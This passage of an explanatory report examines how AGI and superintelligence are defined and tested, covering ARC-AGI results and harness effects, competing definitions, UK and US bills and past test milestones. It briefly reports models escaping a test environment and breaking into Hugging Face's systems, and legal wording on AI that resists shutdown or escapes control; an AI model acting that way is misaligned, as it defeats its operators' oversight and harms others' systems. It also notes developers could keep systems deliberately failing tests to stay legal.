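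People find most of these tasks easy. Two testers solved 97% and 98% of the private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and a task takes about 30 seconds on average. Machines did badly for years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Scores rose with models that reason at length before answering. One of these, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to figures from Chollet quoted in Willison (2024).

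ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, so a test-taker might have to apply several in sequence or infer what a symbol stood for. People needed about five minutes per task. Two to ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, and the best contest entry scored 24%. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026. The winner of the 2026 contest, whose results came out on December 4, scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

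Some of that rise may come from extra practice rather than a better ability to learn. The official test tasks are private, but a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not, and cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. The model received the grids as numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. It had evidently met ARC data in training, though the test doesn't show how much of its score depended on that.

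### Games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet listed the fixed format of his test as one of its weaknesses, because real problem-solving usually involves trying things out. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 short games, 110 of them private. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Without instructions, the player has to discover the controls and the aim by experiment, then apply them on harder levels. To avoid near-duplicates, the designers asked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

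Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore about people as a group, and a typical person might well fail some of them.

An AI's score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap, where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the number taken by a fairly typical performer among the people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as this human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

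*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games in a 2025 preview, while the best AI entry scored 12.58%. At the full launch, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Slow play could in principle produce scores that low, since an AI that finished every level but took five times as many actions as a human would score only 4%. But ARC Prize later found that frontier models usually either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do, so the models at launch had probably failed to understand most of the games.

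Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 1% in the spring, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% (ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026)). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

### What a harness changes

With the Standard harness, a model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets too long. OpenAI had already complained about the official setup in the summer, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under it. OpenAI said the model beat Opus 5 when run with OpenAI's own settings, which retained the reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*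 reports that one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older interface without features that Claude's already had.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard scores for the two November models below come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Their higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. That page doesn't list the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run. Faisal also confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra used an adapter for its 100%.

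| Model | Date | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% (presumably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness changes which of the November models comes first. Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points with the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two points with what seem to be the adapters.

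ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, which suggest a cause for the gap between the Standard harness and the adapter. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, but never below 96.7% with the adapter, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The model and the private games were the same, so Astra was clearly able to work out the rules. With the Standard harness, it often couldn't keep track of them through its own notes, even though those notes were good enough to include a compact code for objects, positions and plans. Much of the Standard score therefore measures how well a model copes with losing its earlier reasoning after every move.

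ARC Prize says the two harnesses are useful for answering different questions. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human players had no notepad, but they didn't forget their reasoning between moves, and most people would play worse if they did.

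A harness can also supply the strategy, which is a more serious problem for a test of learning. A team at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but in a separate case the model scored 0% with or without it. In Chollet's terms, the team had added priors that suited some games and not others. The adapter's features are meant for long conversations of any kind, and they improved results across private games, so the improvement looks much less like skill supplied in advance.

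### More efficient than people, but in what?

With the adapter and at its maximum effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI might need substantially more actions than a person even in the games it completed.

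The measure counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking is not counted, so a system may consider thousands of possible moves before making one. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, but counting actions measures only experience, and the test controls for priors by trying to make the games unfamiliar. If a developer had trained a model on thousands of imitation games, the score would not distinguish the effect of that training from fast learning.

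*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that playing as efficiently as a person doesn't show that a model has formed the same concepts or revised its hypotheses in the same way. This matters for predicting how the model will behave when the rules change halfway through a game, but less for the narrower claim that Astra can learn these games quickly, which the results support well.

ARC Prize warned at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. Unlike a player of these games, a new employee faces colleagues who change their minds, goals that nobody has settled and mistakes that can't be undone by restarting. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Even a perfect score on 55 games would leave most of those skills untested.

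### Which tasks should it learn?

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the comparison with human efficiency but keep the emphasis on learning. Their proposed replacement for AGI, superhuman adaptable intelligence, would learn to outdo people at human tasks and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They call testing skills one by one "a Sisyphean endeavor" and intend this single metric to replace the ever-growing set of benchmarks that, in their view, OpenAI's Charter requires.

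They also deny that one system should be best at everything. An AI that predicts protein structures need not also fold laundry, because a specialist will usually do each job better. This view fits their definition if the same learner can produce many specialised copies of itself, much as one medical school produces both surgeons and psychiatrists.

Learning speed has to be measured on particular tasks. Suppose system X needs one hour to learn a new programming language and 100 hours to learn to mediate between quarrelling neighbours, while system Y needs ten hours for each. If the two tasks count equally, X averages 50.5 hours and Y averages ten, so Y is the faster learner. If programming carries 95% of the weight, X's average falls to about six hours and X is faster. An evaluator therefore still has to choose and weight the tasks, but the list now covers skills a system might acquire instead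 of skills it already has.

Goldfeder and colleagues partly concede this. They count tasks beyond human reach only if they have "utility", to exclude an infinite number of useless ones, but they leave utility undefined and call the choice of definition largely separate from their argument. That choice still affects their metric, because it can reverse a ranking. Chollet is more open about the problem. His formula averages over a stated scope of tasks, each weighted by *ω*, and he calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". He proposes using the tasks that matter to people, which brings back the difficulties of identifying those tasks.

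A test of learning has a further problem that a test of skill lacks, because its tasks must be new to the system. A system that knows Spanish will learn Portuguese quickly, but that is weak evidence of how fast it would learn Korean. What counts as new depends on what the system already knows, and evaluators rarely know everything in its training data. Once a test is famous, developers can also prepare systems for its type of task, which then stops being new. ARC has needed three versions in seven years, and its designers are already considering what the next should measure. Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint about ever-growing benchmarks also applies to their own proposal.

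### Could a few tasks be enough?

A defender can reply that a general learning mechanism doesn't need to be tested on every task. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) argues that a more intelligent system, in Chollet's sense, is also more general, because efficient learning can be applied to a broader range of skills. If that is right, we could test the mechanism on a few varied tasks and infer from the results how well it would do on others.

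Learning some tasks efficiently doesn't guarantee learning others efficiently. A system might learn board games very quickly from little experience and be hopeless at learning to comfort anyone. The No Free Lunch theorems also rule out a learner that is best at every possible problem, so efficiency always depends on some match between the learner and its tasks. Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, which is far more than human bodies evolved to do, but can't survive at the bottom of the ocean.

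The ARC tests give some evidence of how well learning ability transfers between tasks. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. All three are abstract puzzles on coloured grids, designed by the same organisation to draw on the same basic knowledge. Even so, the ability to infer a rule from examples, which the first two test, poorly predicted the ability to discover one by experiment, which the third tests. OpenAI reported a higher score when the model retained its reasoning, which suggests that the official harness caused part of the gap. That weakens the case against a general mechanism, but it also means that a model can have such a mechanism and still fail because it lacks something else.

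Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established the validity of his test, and called his hope that an ARC solver would handle a wide range of human tasks "highly speculative". Researchers could check this by measuring how quickly many different systems learn many different things. If how fast a system learns games predicted how fast it learns accounting or nursing, even for systems built in unusual ways, a short test would be enough.

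Even without that result, testing learning may shorten the list. Instead of subjects, evaluators could sample ways of learning: from examples, from experiment, from a manual, from watching an expert, from a colleague's criticism, or from months of practice. There are far fewer ways of learning than jobs. The three ARC tests cover learning from examples and from experiment, in sessions that take a person a few minutes, but they don't test whether a system can learn from a colleague over a year.

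### Does a system that knows everything need to learn?

Chollet's measure gives a system almost no credit for a task it could already do before training, because the generalisation difficulty is close to zero. Chollet accepts this. Oddly, a system that could do every existing job from the start might in principle score lower than a quick child who could do none of them.

How a translator got the skill doesn't matter to someone who needs a contract translated. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in March that developers could automate any field in which the model had enough background knowledge and a way to check its answers exactly, and that investment would make this possible in one field after another. If developers did this in nearly every valuable field, their system could transform the economy without learning anything quickly. A definition of AGI meant to predict economic effects should count that system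 as AGI, though one meant to explain what makes minds flexible might not.

But advance training can't supply facts that don't exist yet or that nobody outside one office has written down. A tax adviser has to deal with a law passed last week, and a nurse with a patient whose symptoms match no textbook case. Even an experienced secretary spends the first month in a new job finding out who needs to see what. How much a knowledgeable system must learn therefore depends on how fast its work changes and how much of that work is specific to one workplace. It might have to learn very little to proofread, but a great deal to run a company through a crisis.

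A definition could give credit for both existing knowledge and fast learning by limiting preparation time. For example, it might count a task as one the system can do if the system reaches the required standard after at most 40 hours of preparation. Existing knowledge would then help instead of lowering the score, and fast learning would make up for gaps. Evaluators would use unfamiliar tasks to test the learning, but to claim that the system already knows how to do nearly all other tasks, they would still need to say what those tasks are.

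## Is the problem harder for superintelligence?

When evaluators test a system for AGI, they can compare it with people doing the same tasks, and those people can usually tell whether the system's answers are good. Both checks are less reliable for superintelligence, because a system that far exceeds humans may do tasks that no person can do and give answers that its testers cannot judge.

### Better than which humans?

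Definitions of superintelligence differ in which humans the system must outperform. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass the cleverest person. Bostrom's 1998 definition refers to the best human brains, while his later one, which covers "virtually all domains of interest", refers to humans without specifying the best. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its supporters include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes the statement's call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

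"All humans" could mean each person separately or humanity working together. No one could design an airliner alone, so a system that designed a crude but airworthy one would outperform every person at that task, but it would still do much worse than Boeing.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place AGI at the level of the median individual on most cognitive tasks, whereas an ASI must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. The team works mostly at Google DeepMind and includes Legg and Hutter. As a rough standard for ASI, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group and work perhaps ten times faster. Bostrom had refused to count a company as a superintelligence, but Genewein and colleagues allow one ASI to consist of millions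 of copies of a model. Because they compare ASI with human groups, they don't have to separate individuals from collectives.

| Definition | Whom the system must beat | Could anyone make the comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | the cleverest person | yes, if the best people at each activity take part |
| Bostrom, later wording | "humans" | only after someone decides which humans |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "all humans" | yes for each person separately, no for humanity together |
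| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of experts | no, because the group is hypothetical |

If an evaluator hired 20,000 experts at $150,000 a year, the human side of the comparison would cost $30 billion for one task. The experts would also have to forget everything learned in their fields since 2010. The history of science is a partial substitute, because it shows which problems large research communities had failed to solve by then. But it covers only problems that many people had seriously tried to solve.

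The limit to 2010 technology keeps the human standard fixed, because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could always match an ASI by building one and letting it do the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years and 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI by "human obsolescence", meaning that a system is an ASI if it performs almost identically with and without the help of a large group of people. This would be easier to test, since evaluators could run the system both ways and would not need a hypothetical research field. They set the definition aside for two reasons. It might be much harder to meet, because people could still contribute something to systems that already outperform any unaided group. It could also wrongly suggest that people would no longer matter, when they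 would still be needed to direct an ASI towards results they find worthwhile. The second reason is more an objection to the name than to the test, but the first would change which systems count as ASI.

A system that matched the best experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between Genewein and colleagues' definitions of AGI and ASI. They say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, since no person has such breadth. But it would fail Good's definition, because it would not surpass the best person at anything.

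### Tasks that no human can do

Computers already do some things that no unaided person can. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists several in *Human ≠ AGI* that narrow systems could do by 2020. They could recover passwords from the sound of typing, estimate a speaker's face from a voice recording, and predict from images of the retina how old people were and whether they smoked.

On a task like this, humans score close to zero or no better than a guess, so any success surpasses them. Suppose people recover none of the passwords from a set of recordings, one program recovers 1% and another recovers 95%. Both programs beat every human, but the second is a much greater security threat. ARC-AGI-3's scoring compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number a person takes, so it would not work for a game that no person could finish. Evaluators can instead set an absolute standard,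 such as recovering 90% of the passwords, or compare machines with one another.

Some tasks may be impossible for people to learn. To identify them, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person could learn a task and checking whether 120 years would be enough. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read about 10.5 billion words in that time. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, so a skill that required that much reading would be beyond any human. But this reasoning only holds if there is no faster way to learn the skill, and people learn to speak from far less language than these models receive.

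Yampolskiy uses such examples to separate human-level intelligence from general intelligence. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and humans do not meet that standard. People also tend to overlook what they cannot do. Intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can perform, and he quotes LeCun's remark that "we can't imagine tasks that are outside of our comprehension". A list compiled from human jobs and hobbies would probably leave out recovering passwords from keystrokes, although a security agency would want to know about that ability.

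Whether this omission is a mistake depends on the definition. Bostrom refers to "domains of interest" and Genewein and colleagues to "human activity". Both phrases exclude many tasks that no one cares about, so a list of human activities may come close to what these researchers intend. But people's interests change with what becomes possible. Few doctors would have thought of looking for signs of smoking in the retina before software could find them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a measure could be limited to tasks of "current and future human interest", but nobody can list the future ones.

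Yampolskiy also concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. Bostrom had distinguished three forms of superintelligence: one that thinks faster than people, one that combines many minds, and one that thinks better. Yampolskiy argues that an agent that could learn anything learnable could achieve all three. This is plausible under his definition of AGI, but that definition is far more demanding than the usual one. He then infers "from definitions" that superintelligence would arrive suddenly, which does not follow. Engineers might take 50 years to get from human-level AI to a system that can learn everything. If only the final system is called "AGI", those 50 years come before AGI, but the transition takes just as long.

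### Who can mark the answers?

People may be unable to grade a task they care about a great deal. Suppose experts write the answer key for 100 difficult medical questions and get ten of them wrong. A system that always gives the true answer scores 90, while one that imitates the experts, including their mistakes, scores 100. Having experts compare answers, as in GDPval, doesn't fully solve this, because they may reject a plan whose advantages they don't understand.

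Evaluators can sometimes wait for the result, checking a weather forecast the next day or a cancer treatment after some years. A plan to prevent a war is much harder to check, because if no war breaks out, nobody can be sure the plan was the reason.

However, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A sudoku that took an hour to solve takes a minute to check. In mathematics, people can write proofs in a formal language and have a program such as Lean verify every step, so they can trust a proof without trusting whoever found it. Genewein and colleagues mention an example from 2026, when AI proposed a Lean-formalised proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The conjecture implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.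 People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof. Human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026).

An open problem also provides a human baseline of a sort, since the people who worked on it had not solved it. Games are similar, because a spectator can see who won without knowing the best moves. Evaluators can therefore establish superhuman performance at some tasks without being superhuman themselves.

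Tasks with checkable answers are a biased sample of what people care about, which makes it hard to generalise from them to other tasks. Developers can train models on these tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, so a model's advantage over people may be largest where it is easiest to measure.

### Could one task be decisive?

Good's argument suggests a way to avoid listing the relevant tasks. If designing machines leads to better machines of every kind, perhaps evaluators need to test only that ability. A definition based on automated AI research applies the same idea, since its criterion is whether a system can do the work of AI researchers.

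Genewein and colleagues treat this kind of recursive improvement as one of four possible paths from AGI to ASI, along with making AGI larger, finding new approaches to AI, and combining many agents. If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting systems may speed it up further, and the rate of growth may increase. Frictions such as a shortage of resources usually slow such growth, but Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when these frictions would start to matter here.

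How much a system improves through repeated redesign depends on whether the gains shrink from round to round. If every round improves the system by 10%, it will be about 117 times better after 50 rounds. If the first round gives 10% and each later gain is half the one before, it will never become more than about 21% better. Both systems could start out better than any human at designing AI, so passing that test doesn't guarantee superintelligence.

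A definition based on automated AI research would therefore describe a possible cause of superintelligence rather than superintelligence itself. A system might do all the work of an AI laboratory and still be poor at nursing or running a court. Superintelligence might also come from one of the other paths. Research includes choosing questions, writing software, interpreting results and deciding when to stop, so an evaluator would still need a list of tasks, though a much shorter one. The test results could give early warning of rapid progress.

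*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) offers a proof that a self-improving "baby AGI" becomes superintelligent in finite time. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that wherever the system's lead over experts is too small, the lead grows by at least some fixed amount for each unit of resources spent. For example, if the required lead is 2, a lead that starts at zero and grows by at least 0.1 with every million dollars must reach it within $20 million. The theorem shows what continued improvement would lead to, but people who doubt that AI will keep improving at such a rate would reject this assumption.

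### A formula for superhuman coverage

Chojecki's scale takes its name from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. Its top level, AAI-5, is superintelligence. An evaluator divides a fixed set of tasks into families, and gives both the AI and a group of experts a score between 0 and 1 for each task. For family *F*, the AI's margin is

*m*(*F*) = *L* / (*s* / √*n*)

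where *L* is its average lead over the experts, *s* is the standard deviation of the lead from task to task, and *n* is the number of tasks. The AI covers the family if *m*(*F*) reaches a published threshold, such as 2. Coverage, written Γ, is the share of families it covers:

Γ = (number of families covered) / (number of families)

Chojecki requires Γ to be at least 0.95 and the margin to reach the threshold in every family. Chojecki notes that the second requirement already makes Γ equal to 1, and that the 0.95 remains only as a reminder.

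The formula states the comparator and the required share explicitly, which most definitions of superintelligence do not. But the margin measures how confident an evaluator can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is, so a tiny lead can pass if there are enough tasks. Suppose the AI leads by an average of 0.01 and *s* is 0.1. With 25 tasks in the family, its margin is 0.5 and it fails. With 400 tasks, the same lead gives a margin of 2 and it passes. To capture Good's "far surpass", the formula would also need a condition on the size of the lead.

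Easy tasks cause the opposite problem, because if the experts get a perfect score on every task in a family, no system can score higher. Even an AI that made no mistakes would have a lead of zero and could not cover that family, so one family of simple sums would prevent any system from qualifying. An evaluator could leave out tasks that people already do perfectly, or give credit for doing them faster, but would have to write either rule into the definition.

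Chojecki also requires an AAI-5 system to be economically competitive and to keep discovering useful new tools or improving itself. A system that surpassed experts at everything but had stopped improving would not qualify. These conditions describe how a superintelligence might develop and what it might be worth. The coverage formula comes closer to defining superintelligence itself, but only for the task families in one fixed set, so somebody still has to show that those families represent the rest.

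### Defining superintelligence by its effects

Lawmakers have a practical reason to avoid listing the relevant tasks, because they usually care less about intelligence than about what a powerful system might do. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction risk from AI, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

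According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Deciding whether a system meets this definition doesn't require a list of human tasks, because a security agency could test whether the system can break into government networks or resist being shut down, much as it already assesses other threats.

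This wording defines a danger that superintelligence might pose. It might cover a program that could only disable the government's communications, because, as Yampolskiy points out, a system can be dangerous even if it surpasses humans in only a few strategic areas. It might also exclude a system that outperformed every research institute but could not escape its operators' control. That may be the right result for a law about national security, but "superintelligence" is then a misleading name for what the law forbids.

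The definition would still be hard to apply before any damage occurs. According to Mondaq, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. That is evidence that models can get around some controls, but a company's security team is weaker than a state. The regulator would have to judge how far such results apply to stronger opponents, which is the same kind of inference that a test suite requires.

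Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government says the bill is not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives November 13 as the date of the next debate, but describes the bill as unlikely to get much further because private members' bills rarely become law.

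### Could a regulator apply the American wording?

The main American bills define superintelligence by both tasks and effects. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, lists three characteristics, all of which a system must have to count as superintelligence. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence outright. Under their definition, a system would need to meet either a task-based criterion or an effect-based one.

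Sanders and Casar have changed the wording of their task-based criterion. Their early summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition they unveiled with the bill on September 23, 2026 covered AI that "exceeds" humans across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

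| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | How much of this must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | works autonomously for long periods; matches or exceeds humans across most domains or tasks; could potentially modify itself to escape control | all of it |
| Sanders and Casar, early summary | matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks; can disempower humanity | either part |
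| Sanders and Casar, later wording | exceeds humans across most domains; can destroy or disempower humanity | either part |

The word "match" in the early summary would have extended the ban on superintelligence to AGI, since a system that equals people across a broad range of tasks is an AGI by many definitions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced his plan on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman thought might qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the ban might have covered a product that was already on sale. The later wording, "exceeds", makes this less likely, but it doesn't require a system to far exceed people, and neither version specifies which humans the system is compared with.

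A regulator would have to settle those questions, decide what the domains are, and decide how to count "most" of them. As with any list of tasks, merging or splitting the domains could change whether a system counts as superintelligent. This matters more in criminal law than in a scientific paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations, and American courts can strike down criminal laws too vague for people to know what is forbidden.

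Both American bills also use a criterion much easier to apply, the amount of computation used to train a system. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires developers to take part in a government testing programme if they train a system with more than 10^26 operations. The developer's duties therefore don't depend on the definition of superintelligence, though the programme would help Congress judge whether systems might reach it. Sanders and Casar's bill sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for its pause on advanced AI, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The bill was still in committee in November.

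An official can check a number of operations against a developer's records, but that number is a poor guide to ability over time. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years. Sanders and Casar's bill allows for this by having the threshold adjusted annually, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's requires Congress to approve any new definition.

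The American government has made the term "superintelligence" less precise. In September 2026, President Trump said he had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, Common Dreams reports. The US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An official document about "super intelligence" may now concern an ordinary chatbot, although courts would still interpret a bill using the bill's own definition.

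A regulator could make the task-based wording enforceable by publishing a set of tests, a human standard for each, and the maximum number of tests a system may pass. Developers would then know in advance what the law forbids. But they could also keep a system legal by making it fail enough tests to stay within the limit, regardless of what it could do on tasks outside the set.

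## What happened when real systems met fixed lists of tests?

Since 1950, researchers have named tasks that would mark the arrival of intelligent machines. A regulator who published a set of tests for superintelligence would be doing the same. Machines have passed some of the researchers' tests, and people's reactions show how much they were willing to infer from the results.

### The Turing test and the coffee test

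In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then tries to tell which is which. The judge may raise any subject, and so can test a wide range of abilities without a list. Turing expected that within about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

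A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reached that mark in 2014 by fooling a third of its judges. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its clumsy English and the gaps in its knowledge, and few researchers took the result as a sign of intelligence. A 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen was more convincing. GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of games when told to play a certain kind of person, and in 36% without those instructions. Both figures meet Turing's standard, but the judges mostly made small talk, so the conversations covered little of what people can do. OpenAI did not claim that GPT-4.5 was an AGI.

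The coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is much more specific. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes it as requiring a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The task is a proxy for practical common sense, such as guessing which cupboard holds the filters. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens in unfamiliar homes, and others making espresso on a machine they had practised with. Neither demonstration passes the test, which requires making coffee in an unfamiliar home with an unfamiliar machine. Even a robot that passed might have trained on thousands of kitchens and be unable to do anything else.

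### The Metaculus questions

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when AGI will arrive, so the site needs criteria that someone can check. Its question about "weakly general" AI has four criteria, and a single system must meet them all.

| Criterion | Progress |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test, but the Loebner contest last ran in 2019 |
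| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense | GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one large set in 2023, and later models are much stronger |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | GPT-4 reached about the 89th percentile in 2023, but had probably seen many more papers |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Specialised programs have mastered it, but only after far more play |

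These criteria were meant to stand for conversation, common sense, reasoning and learning. A current model probably has most of the required skills, but it could still fail on a technicality, such as the limit on SAT papers in its training data. That limit made sense as a guard against memorisation, but hardly any model trained on the public internet could meet it.

A harder Metaculus question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assemble a model car and program well. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and score at least 75% in every subject. Leading models passed the 90% average in 2024, but researchers who rechecked part of the exam that year found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system with perfect knowledge of virology might therefore score below 75% in that subject. The exam also doesn't test whether a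 system can build the car.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus and Brundage (2024) chose ten tasks for a bet, at ten-to-one odds, on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Four of the tasks are to follow a new film, understand a new novel, write accurate obituaries and quickly learn almost any new video game. Three more are to write legal briefs without invented cases, produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write Oscar-worthy screenplays and make Nobel-worthy discoveries.

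Marcus and Brundage proposed that success at eight or more of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A system that did everything except the three prize-level tasks would score seven, so reaching eight requires doing at least one thing that almost no human can do. Some commenters on the announcement objected that this was closer to superintelligence. Others pointed out that the terms did not require repeated success, so one lucky legal brief might count, and that 10,000 lines of code take far more work in some programming languages than in others. One of the bettors answered that the judges had broad discretion.

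After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, in a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread. There was already partial evidence of success. Astra had learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people needed. Within days of its release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra had converted the proof into a form that a computer could check. This evidence covers one proof and some small puzzle games, which is less than the "arbitrary" proofs and "almost any" video game that the tasks specify.

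Even a specific prediction can be hard to score. A forecaster at the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. On closer inspection, it was ambiguous whether the prediction had failed, though it had seemed plainly wrong after a run of AI proofs.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

At Astra's launch on September 3, Greg Brockman said that in a few years people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) adds that he stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, often at superhuman speed. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

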